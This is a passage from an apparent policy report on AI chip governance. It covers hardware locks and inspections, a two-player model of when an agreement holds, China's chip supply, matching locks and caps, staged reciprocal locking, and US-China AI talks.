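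On 3 January 2006, Iran gave notice that it would resume enrichment research on 9 January, after a suspension that it described as voluntary and not legally binding. The IAEA (2006) confirmed that Iran had begun removing seals at Natanz and two related sites from centrifuge parts, special metals, manufacturing equipment and two cylinders of uranium gas. The hall where the centrifuges would run, and the stations that fed gas in and out, remained under the agency's seals and cameras, so inspectors could keep watching the work after the suspension ended.

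Governments reacted faster to Iran than they had to North Korea. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) shows that on 4 February the board called on Iran to suspend enrichment again and had the matter reported to the Security Council the same day. Two days later Iran stopped allowing the wider inspections it had voluntarily accepted, and asked the agency to remove its extra surveillance by the middle of the month. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

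The warning produced a diplomatic response within about a month, but it did not restore the suspension, and the inspectors lost some of their access because of the response. A rival that reacts to a minor breach could likewise lose the evidence it needs to detect a serious one. The leader's offer should therefore keep some inspection rights in force during a dispute and treat their withdrawal as a separate breach.

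Both governments also denied wrongdoing. North Korea argued that the freeze was part of its deal with Washington and did not concern the agency. Iran said its suspension had been voluntary. The agency disagreed with North Korea, but the dispute made it easier for other governments to hesitate. If the leader's offer is a political promise and not a treaty, the leader could also argue that it has the right to remove the lock.

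### A model of when an agreement holds

The nuclear cases raise the question of why a state would keep its seals in place. In an appendix to their report, Aarne and Petrie answer it for AI with a simple two-player model. Both players have joined an agreement based on flexHEG chips, and each can keep to it or break it in secret. If one detects that the other has broken the agreement, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race.

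The value of the agreement, with the present balance of power intact, is set at 1. U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins, provided there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The agreement holds if breaking it is worth less than keeping it:

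U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe might be 10%. The value of winning is a compromise between a state that wants as much as it can get and one that mostly wants to keep what it has. The chance of catastrophe is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median researcher saw at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. With these figures, the agreement holds while P(W|D) stays below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74. The main text of their report gives the limit as 75%, which is slightly too high because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 is 1.0125, and the product must stay below 1.

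The result changes sharply with the value of winning, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If it is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, and a state with only slightly better than even odds would cheat. They also concede that states would probably prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI. Suppose losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0. The condition becomes

(1 − P(doom)) × [U(W) × P(W|D) + 0.3 × (1 − P(W|D))] < 1,

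and the limit in the first example drops from 0.74 to about 0.68.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Highest safe P(W\|D) if losing is worth 0 | If losing is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 2 | One third | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The last figure in the third row is below one half, so in that case an agreement between two equal states would be unstable even if each could respond instantly to the other's breach.

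If the chance of catastrophe is high enough, the agreement holds whatever the odds of winning. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at P(doom) above 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is one third, not two thirds, so the agreement is more robust in that case than they claim. The two formulas give the same threshold only when U(W) is 2.

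Warning time affects the model through P(W|D), the cheater's chance of winning. If the other side detects a breach immediately, the first to cheat gains almost nothing, so two equal states still have about even odds. Slow detection might raise the cheater's chance to 80% or 90%. Aarne and Petrie think flexHEG inspections could probably detect cheating quickly enough to keep that chance below 74%.

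That argument assumes two equal states, but the leader makes its offer while ahead. Suppose the leader would win an open race 80% of the time. With the suggested values, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, so it would not sign. Aarne and Petrie note that it might still sign on other plausible values. For example, it would sign if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. They also suggest that the weaker state could offer concessions. The leader would need a deal worth at least 8% more than the equal one, and the rival could easily offer that, since an open race is worth only 0.27 to it.

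A quick alarm restrains a clear leader much less than it restrains an equal. If the rival notices a breach on the first day and only rejoins the race, the leader still has the 80% chance it had without any agreement. To make cheating unattractive, the rival's response has to bring that chance below 74%, so it must take away something the leader would have had in an ordinary race.

### Reports or enforced rules

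Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare a verification-based agreement, in which chips report what they do but block nothing, with a ruleset-based one, in which chips block forbidden work. They think the verification-based agreement is likely to be more stable, provided that honest reporting is enough to deal with the danger.

Their reason is how quickly the other side can respond. If chips only report, a state that detects cheating can immediately use its own unrestricted chips for the same work. If chips enforce the rules, the cheating state may have spent years secretly learning to defeat the lock, while the other side's chips are still locked and may take a long time to unlock. The cheating state keeps its lead for longer, so P(W|D) is higher.

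Reports have the opposite weakness, because they leave every chip capable of forbidden work. If the agreement collapses, both sides could begin an extremely fast race with all the computing they have accumulated. Aarne and Petrie add that this danger might make a verification-based agreement more stable, since anyone thinking of breaking it would face a higher P(doom). That holds only if governments take the risk as seriously as the model assumes.

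They make an exception for a world in which a very short breach could be decisive, because a response would come too late and the chips would have to prevent the breach. With reports arriving almost in real time, a breach might have to be decisive within a few hours to succeed before a response, and in April 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible. Ammann, who worked on the same flexHEG reports, and Hastings-Woodhouse take a stricter view. They argue that a catastrophe could make any later penalty pointless, so an assurance system has to prevent violations as well as deter them.

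Under a one-sided offer, only the leader's chips carry the lock, so the rival is free to respond from the first day and the main objection to enforced rules disappears. The leader would need time to undo its lock, while under a reporting system it could start forbidden work within the hour. Enforced rules therefore give the rival more warning than reports would. The objection would return if the rival also agreed to lock its chips.

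### The growing stock behind the lock

An agreement that lets computing capacity grow makes its own collapse more dangerous. Critics have said this about Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a deal between the United States and China. Under Plan A, the two countries would slow AI development, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing capacity would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, those chips would drive a much faster race than the one the deal was meant to avoid. Gan's example agreement, which lasts 18.9 months, would expire well before the end of a five-year pause.

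*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes an open breakdown as a bigger risk than a secret project. That is plausible for the leader's offer too, at least once inspectors have found most of the old chips, because a secret project has to remain small, while a change of government or a crisis could end the agreement overnight. If so, much of the effort spent on finding hidden clusters should go instead into planning for the day the leader openly leaves.

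Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, explains in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* how the plan would handle a failed deal. Both sides should return to roughly where they were before the deal, so the computing capacity built since then must be eliminated. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. They could also build in third countries, such as Mongolia for American sites and Canada for Chinese ones, where the other side could destroy the sites without bloodshed.

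A kill switch inside the chip would not work if the leader had already defeated the chip's lock. A rival could still reach a data centre in Mongolia whatever the leader did to the chips, but Mongolia's neighbours would then have physical access to some of the leader's most valuable machines. The United States would presumably find either arrangement harder to accept than a licence that expires. Giving a rival the power to destroy chips is also much more dangerous if someone steals that power or uses it by mistake, because a new licence could not restart the destroyed chips.

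### What the rival can do with a warning

The possible responses differ in speed and in whether they touch the computing that the leader is actually misusing.

| Response | How soon it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to renew licences | When the current licences run out | Stops only chips that still have a working lock, and needs the neutral's help |
| Have suppliers withhold chips, memory or packaging | At once for packaging, later for parts in stock | Does not reach finished chips, and the suppliers may give way |
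| Disable or seize chips kept abroad | Hours to days | Needs the host's consent or an attack on its territory |
| Speed up its own AI work | Months to years | Leaves the leader's chips untouched |
| Strengthen its nuclear forces | Years | May start an arms race |

Sabotage remains available throughout, with the dangers already described.

Refusing licences can deter a secret run on unlocked chips, even though it seems unable to stop the run itself. If 90% of the leader's computing is still locked, the rival and the neutral can shut down most of its AI industry while the run is under way. This threat gives the leader a reason to unlock the other chips first, which is a visible breach. It also gives the leader a reason to run its hospitals and banks on unlocked chips, so exemptions that protect essential services weaken the threat.

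Strengthening nuclear forces takes too long to be a response to a surprise breach. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which considers the problem from the American side, says that changes to systems critical for strategic defence generally take a very long time. If AI sped up science, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than the defender could repair them. For example, the US government awarded the main contract for Sentinel, its new land-based missile, in 2020 and planned the first deployment for 2029, but in 2024 it announced a delay of several years. A rival that expects to rely on stronger nuclear forces has to start strengthening them when it accepts the lock, before any breach occurs.

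Any response must also be one that the rival would actually choose when the time came. According to Gan, restarting AI development after a breach is worthwhile only if the strategic position the country recovers is worth more than the extra development cost and the extra risk of catastrophe. In the baseline example the gain is 1.2 and the cost 0.8, so the threat is credible. But the cost rises with how much the country values survival for its own sake. If that value were more than three times as high, restarting would no longer be worthwhile, so the country most worried about AI would have the least credible threat to race.

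Racing is an especially weak threat under the leader's offer because the rival never stopped racing. Unlike Gan's country, which has a paused programme to restart, a rival with unlocked chips is presumably already using them as well as it can. The rival's other responses would hurt it less. Withholding a signature would do it almost no harm, so the leader has little reason to doubt that it would do so. An embargo is less certain, since the suppliers would lose money and perhaps American protection.

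Responses also have to take effect before the leader becomes dominant. Patell and Guest observe that states usually hold each other to promises through repeated dealings, which depends on the others still being able to retaliate later. That favours responses already in place when the breach happens, such as short licences, over sanctions that governments have yet to negotiate.

### Deciding in advance

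Having the means to retaliate is not the same as being ready to use them. A critical essay on Plan A, *AI 2040*, objects that the deal sets out in detail how each side could destroy the other's computing but has no actual decision procedures. The leader's offer would have the same fault if it listed breaches without saying who judges them, by when, and what follows. A first draft could run like this:

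1. A suspicious sign goes to the rival and the neutral on the same day. The leader has three days to explain it and must admit inspectors to the site.
2. Inspectors report within a further week. Until then, the leader's chips receive only short licences.
3. If the leader blocks the inspection or cannot explain the evidence, the neutral must refuse further renewals for the chips at that site, and for any chips the leader reports as missing.
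4. If the inspectors confirm a large breach, or the leader announces that it is leaving, the neutral must join the rival in refusing all renewals, and supplier states halt shipments under laws already in force.

The third and fourth steps bind the neutral because the rival cannot stop renewals on its own. They also make it harder for the leader to gain time by pressing the neutral to wait for more proof.

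The response has to fit within the warning time. It would take three days for an explanation, a week for inspection and 30 days for the last licences to expire, or 40 days in total. In the earlier example, a rival that found the secret cluster on day 90 of the second year would have only 18 days. Weekly licences would shorten the response to 17 days, which would be barely enough, and only if cutting off the locked chips persuaded the leader to stop.

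Responding quickly makes mistakes more likely. If the system produced a false alarm in 1% of weeks, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 41%. The early steps should therefore be reversible and limited to one site, so that an equipment fault does not stop every data centre in the country. A leader that expected frequent false alarms would insist on longer delays, which would leave less time to respond to a real alarm.

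Some breaches will be small or ambiguous, and an agreement that collapsed at the first one would not last long. Aarne and Petrie think recovery is possible if the violation has not given the cheat too large an advantage. The leader could accept more intrusive inspections for a time, and the keyholders could verifiably refuse licences to missing chips, which would make those chips harmless if their locks still worked. Trust would be harder to restore after a secret data centre was discovered, since the rival would not know how many others it had missed.

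## Arranging matching locks when the rival makes its own chips

So far only the leader's chips have carried a lock. That might be enough for a trial of a few months, but over several years it could put the leader at a strategic disadvantage, a risk of one-sided restraint that Baker and colleagues warn about. It might not make anyone safer either. If a poorly secured AI system would help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction, for example, the leader's caution would achieve little while its rival built the same system carelessly.

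The run limit would put the United States at a disadvantage first. China, the likeliest rival, has roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents on its own territory. At the speed assumed throughout, a tenth of them could finish the forbidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 40 days, so China could soon train a model that the United States had promised not to train. The total limit would take longer to have this effect. If the United States froze its stock at the 38 million H100-equivalents it should reach by the end of 2026, and China's grew by two thirds a year, China would need about four and a half years to catch up. But American leaders would foresee this, and the commitment problem would now be China's, because it could not credibly promise to stop at parity.

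The rival could lock its chips too, but this is harder to arrange when it makes them itself. The leader's chips pass through Taiwan and South Korea, where a foreign government can at least ask questions or hold back parts. China is building a domestic supply chain that the leader cannot inspect and can only partly cut off.

### What China can make

Huawei leads China's AI chip designers. The market research firm IDC counted about 2 million accelerators delivered in China in the first half of 2026, and *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, breaks down the total. Nvidia delivered 678,000, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei delivered 572,000. Alibaba's T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. A lock for the rival's fleet would therefore have to fit at least five Chinese designs as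 well as Nvidia's.

Unit counts overstate Huawei's computing capacity because its chips are slower than Nvidia's. In the opinion column *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, Heffernan cites estimates from CNAS and Epoch AI. CNAS estimates that the Ascend 950, Huawei's best current chip, is roughly half as powerful as the H100, which Nvidia launched four years ago. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's newer B300 is about seven times as powerful as the Ascend 950, and expects Huawei to trail by three to four years until at least 2030.

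Huawei's road map, as reported in iXBT's *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026), shows the gap narrowing in memory but hardly at all in arithmetic. These are announced specifications for future chips that nobody has measured.

| Chip | Available | 8-bit operations a second | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 9.6 terabytes a second |
| Nvidia B200 | Since 2024 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 terabytes a second |
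| Huawei Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ | 38.4 terabytes a second |
| Nvidia Rubin | Since 2026 | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | About 22 terabytes a second |

Huawei's yearly output is probably between half a million and 1.3 million H100-equivalents. At its early-2026 pace, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million chips a year, equivalent to 570,000 H100s if each chip matched the Ascend 950. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's shipments, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Chipmakers worldwide were on course to add about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's output would be below 1.3 million even if Nvidia had made all of them.

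That is very little compared with the roughly 24 million that the United States adds in a year. A rival that started making unlocked chips would need years to match its locked ones, while the leader would need about nine months. The run limit is again much easier to break. Huawei would need 11 to 26 days to make the 40,000 H100-equivalents that could finish the forbidden run within a year.

SMIC, China's main chip foundry, makes the computing parts of Huawei's chips on a 7-nanometre process. Heffernan reports that CNAS put SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, at 26% in September 2026, against 90% at TSMC. A low yield makes it easier to hide working chips. A plant with a true yield of 30% could report 26% and hide 13% of its working chips. At a true yield of 90%, it would have to report 78% to hide the same share, which inspectors would find much more suspicious. At Huawei's lower output,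 13% is about 76,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough for the forbidden run in 190 days. Inspectors would have to count the rejected chips and test a sample of them.

High-bandwidth memory is the other bottleneck. The United States has banned exports of it to China since December 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese company can yet produce it in volume. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, reportedly gets a yield of 20% to 30% on its most advanced version, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Yet iXBT's *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) reports that Huawei already fits its Ascend 950 chips with memory of its own design. Huawei does not say who manufactures it. Inspectors could compare memory deliveries with finished chips in the leader's supply chain, but to do the same for Huawei they would need to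 know who makes its memory.

### Imported, smuggled and rented chips

Much of the computing capacity available to China is foreign. ServerNews reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese users have access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and will have 8.8 million in 2027. The count includes Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity rented from foreign cloud companies. The institute puts rented capacity at about 1 million now and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, which leaves 3.6 million in China now and 6 million then. It expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 2027 total.

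The institute's current estimate is well above Epoch AI's count for Chinese companies, which describes the end of 2025 and has a narrower scope.

The leader can already cut off much of the rented capacity. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says the aim is to stop Chinese firms from using such chips in data centres abroad. If the rule works, the institute's forecast for 2027 is too high. China would gain little credit for offering to lock these chips, since the leader could stop it from using them anyway.

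Beijing would have to declare smuggled chips, which might expose the buyers who broke American law to prosecution. If it did not declare them, it would have an unlocked reserve big enough for the forbidden run. Washington would probably have to offer an amnesty for declared chips, which Congress would dislike. Inspectors could check declared Nvidia chips against Nvidia's sales records, which they could not do with Huawei chips.

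### The MATCH Act

China still depends on foreign equipment for lithography, an important step in chipmaking. ASML does not sell its most advanced lithography machines to China, but Chinese plants buy and use some of its older ones. The MATCH Act, an American bill, would further restrict the tools that ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron may sell there. According to Eastland, American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, and the administration would then impose the controls outside the United States. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the current version would require them to get American permission.

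The act was due to go into the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, so it too had good prospects but was not yet law in early December 2026.

The act would slow the growth of SMIC's capacity, so China would need longer to build a fleet of unlocked chips. The permission rule would also give Washington modest leverage over SMIC's plants, because American officials could license maintenance only while inspectors confirmed that a plant was making locked chips. ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, would prefer conditional licensing to a ban.

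This key would last only as long as China needs foreign tools. Heffernan notes that nobody has deployed the more advanced lithography machine that a Shanghai company announced in 2023, but each new restriction gives Beijing more reason to finish one. Tightening equipment controls also undermines the leader's offer of self-restraint, because the rival might conclude that the offer was meant to freeze a gap that the controls had created. Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for matching locks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Washington kept chip export controls out of its September talks with Chinese officials about AI incidents.

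### One lock or two

The simplest reciprocal arrangement would put the same lock on both fleets. Each side would then review one design and know that the other faced identical rules. But a hidden flaw would affect both fleets, and whichever side found it first could keep it secret and escape while the other stayed locked. Separate locks would be unlikely to share a flaw. They would also suit the hardware better, since Nvidia and Huawei connect their chips in different ways. However, the two locks might count operations differently. If Huawei's meter missed some operations that Nvidia's counted, the same cap would be looser for China.

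A sensible compromise is to share the rules, the licence format and the list of keyholders, and let each side's engineers build their own version. Inspectors would then run the same test jobs on both and compare the counts. (Pairing two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, would go further but cost more.)

Matching locks would discourage both countries from refusing to renew licences. If China refused to renew the licences on American chips, the United States could refuse to renew those on Chinese chips. The United States would still have more to lose, because it has about ten times as much computing capacity and probably relies on it more.

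### Enclosures built by the other side

The tamper-protected enclosure is the part that each side could most usefully build for the other, as Aarne and Petrie suggested. A working version might run like this:

1. Each side gives the other the size, heat output and connections of its servers.
2. The builder delivers more enclosures than its rival needs.
3. The side that owns the chips chooses at random which enclosures to install, and takes some of the rest apart to look for transmitters and hidden triggers.
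4. The builder's inspectors watch the installation and later check the seals. Between visits they have no access to the enclosures.

The random choice protects the owner from espionage, and the builder can recognise its own work when it checks for tampering. The builder would have to learn a lot about its rival's servers, and both governments would be reluctant to share those details. China would also have to make far more enclosures than the United States.

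An enclosure that destroys the chip when someone opens it would be harder to accept, because American data centres would then contain large numbers of Chinese-made devices that could destroy their chips. Washington has spent years paying telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their networks. Beijing is similarly distrustful, and Heffernan cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Seals that only record tampering have a much better chance of acceptance, although they can't stop a state from openly breaking them.

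### Checks that work on any chip

The external devices that Baker and colleagues propose avoid many of these difficulties. A network tap that both sides have examined copies the traffic between chips, and a secure computer compares it with the declared work. Analog sensors record power use. A small, physically secured cluster repeats part of the declared work to check that it is genuine, and inspectors assess whether all the declared work accounts for the recorded power use.

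Suppose a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws 100 megawatts, and its declared jobs account for 92 of them. The other 8% could be powering 8,000 H100-equivalents on undeclared work, and these would need almost five years to complete the forbidden run. The same 8% gap across all 3.6 million H100-equivalents in China would amount to 288,000, enough to finish the run in 50 days if they worked together.

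These devices suit the rival's mixed fleet because inspectors can measure how much power a smuggled H100, an Ascend or a Cambricon chip uses without changing its design. The comparison still requires a sample of each type, so Huawei would have to hand over some chips for the trusted cluster. Engineers also have to know how much power a given job should use on each chip, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

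Taps and sensors mainly report information, so they amount to a lock only if the secure computer can act on it. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement by such a system. The most practical start for both sides is therefore to install external checks on existing chips and build the stronger lock into new ones.

### Equal caps and proportional caps

Once both sides accept limits, they have to decide how large each limit should be. Letting each state use the same percentage of its own computing stock sounds fair, and so does letting each use the same absolute amount.

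Suppose the leader has 40 million H100-equivalents and the rival 4 million, which is close to current estimates. Suppose also that hospitals, banks and other essential services need 3.5 million in the leader's country and 1.5 million in the rival's, both invented figures. Whatever remains under the cap can be used to develop AI.

| Rule | Leader's computing left for AI development | Rival's | Who is ahead |
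|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 36.5 million | 2.5 million | Leader, 15-fold |
| Each uses at most half its stock | 16.5 million | 0.5 million | Leader, 33-fold |
| Each uses at most 4 million | 0.5 million | 2.5 million | Rival, 5-fold |
| Leader at most 12 million, rival at most 4 million | 8.5 million | 2.5 million | Leader, 3.4-fold |

Locking an equal percentage on both sides more than doubles the leader's advantage, because essential services take up most of what the rival has left. Locking an equal amount instead puts the rival ahead, because the leader's economy depends more on AI. Each government would therefore call the rule that favours it the fair one.

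China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength. A cap proportional to current chip stocks would lock in an inequality that Beijing regards as partly the result of American export controls.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for the negotiated ratio in the table's last row. It limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases. But many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and at the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A fixed ratio for AI chips might last no longer than the naval one, but the countries could agree to narrow the ratio in stages, paired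 with relief from export controls.

The effect of a cap depends on its unit as well as its size. If each side were allowed the arithmetic capacity of 1 million B200s, China could own 2.25 million of Huawei's 960DT chips, which would have 2.7 times the total memory bandwidth of the 1 million B200s. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, so China would have an advantage in deploying AI systems. A cap on electricity would favour the United States, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them and using more power.

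Equal computing does not mean equal ability either. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for training as China, yet the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. It attributes much of the narrowness of that gap to distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. A leader that accepted parity could lose its lead quickly, although the rival would also have fewer new American models to learn from.

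Under a percentage cap, a state gains by exaggerating its stock of chips. If the rival declared 6 million chips instead of 4 million, a 50% cap would rise from 2 million to 3 million. Inspectors can catch that by asking to see the chips. Under an absolute cap, a state gains by hiding chips, which is much harder to detect.

### Who locks first

The two sides could lock their chips in small alternating steps, so that neither loses much if the other stops. If each step locks the same share of the original stock, the danger grows towards the end. After each side has locked 90%, the leader's last step would leave it with no unlocked chips while the rival still had 400,000 unlocked.

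Locking a fixed fraction of the remaining unlocked chips at each step is safer. For example, the two sides could take turns, starting with the leader, each locking a fifth of its unlocked chips.

| Point in the process | Leader's unlocked stock | Rival's unlocked stock | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 million | 4 million | 10-fold |
| Leader's first step | 32 million | 4 million | 8-fold |
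| Rival's first step | 32 million | 3.2 million | 10-fold |
| Leader's second step | 25.6 million | 3.2 million | 8-fold |
| Rival's second step | 25.6 million | 2.56 million | 10-fold |

The leader can bear the risk of going first, and the rival fears the leader's advantage. If the rival stops after any of the leader's steps without matching it, the leader still has eight times as much unlocked computing. If the leader stops, the rival is no worse off than at the start. If the rival went first, the leader's advantage would rise to 12.5-fold after every step, and the weaker side would carry all the risk. Powell's model also favours small steps.

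These steps protect both sides against betrayal on the total limit, but they give little protection on the run limit until very late. The leader would need 31 rounds to get down to about 40,000 unlocked chips, the point at which the forbidden run would take it a year. At one round a month, that is more than two and a half years, and a month may not be long enough for inspectors to confirm each step. The rival would reach the same point after 21 rounds because it started with fewer chips. The early steps mostly test the equipment and each side's conduct.

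The calculation also assumes that every new chip carries a lock from the start. That rule would lock the leader's computing faster than China's. With the leader's stock growing 2.6-fold a year, locked chips would make up 62% of its total after a year, whereas the Institute for Progress forecasts that about 40% of the computing in China in 2027 would be new. China would therefore have good reason to accept the rule, and the leader might ask it to lock its old chips faster in return.

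Each step also needs to be reversible. The leader's newly locked chips could return to unrestricted use after 60 days unless the neutral party confirmed that the rival had matched them. Without this rule, if the rival cheated, the leader would still need the rival's signature to unlock its own chips. The rival would want the same protection.

Great powers have cut weapons in this way before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching Soviet cuts eight days later. Without a treaty or inspections, both sides moved quickly, but American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Chip locks would need checks from the start, because a state could remove its locks in a building nobody else had seen.

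### What Beijing and Washington have agreed

Chinese officials have mostly encountered chip-level controls as the target, most publicly in the dispute over the H20. After the November rule on overseas data centres, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures, Head Topics reports. A matching lock would require Beijing to accept foreign keys in chips on its own territory. The arrangement would at least be mutual, and Chinese engineers could build the lock, but it would go against the principle Beijing has defended so far.

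China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade consultations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits. Their agreement did not cover caps on computing, locks or inspections.

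They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. China's account of the meeting did not mention AI chips, and the dispute over export controls remained unresolved.

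American experts expect little more for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. One reason, he thinks, is that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither is eager to freeze the present balance.

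The incident channel could still become useful for a lock. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Reports of broken seals or missing chips would need the same three things.
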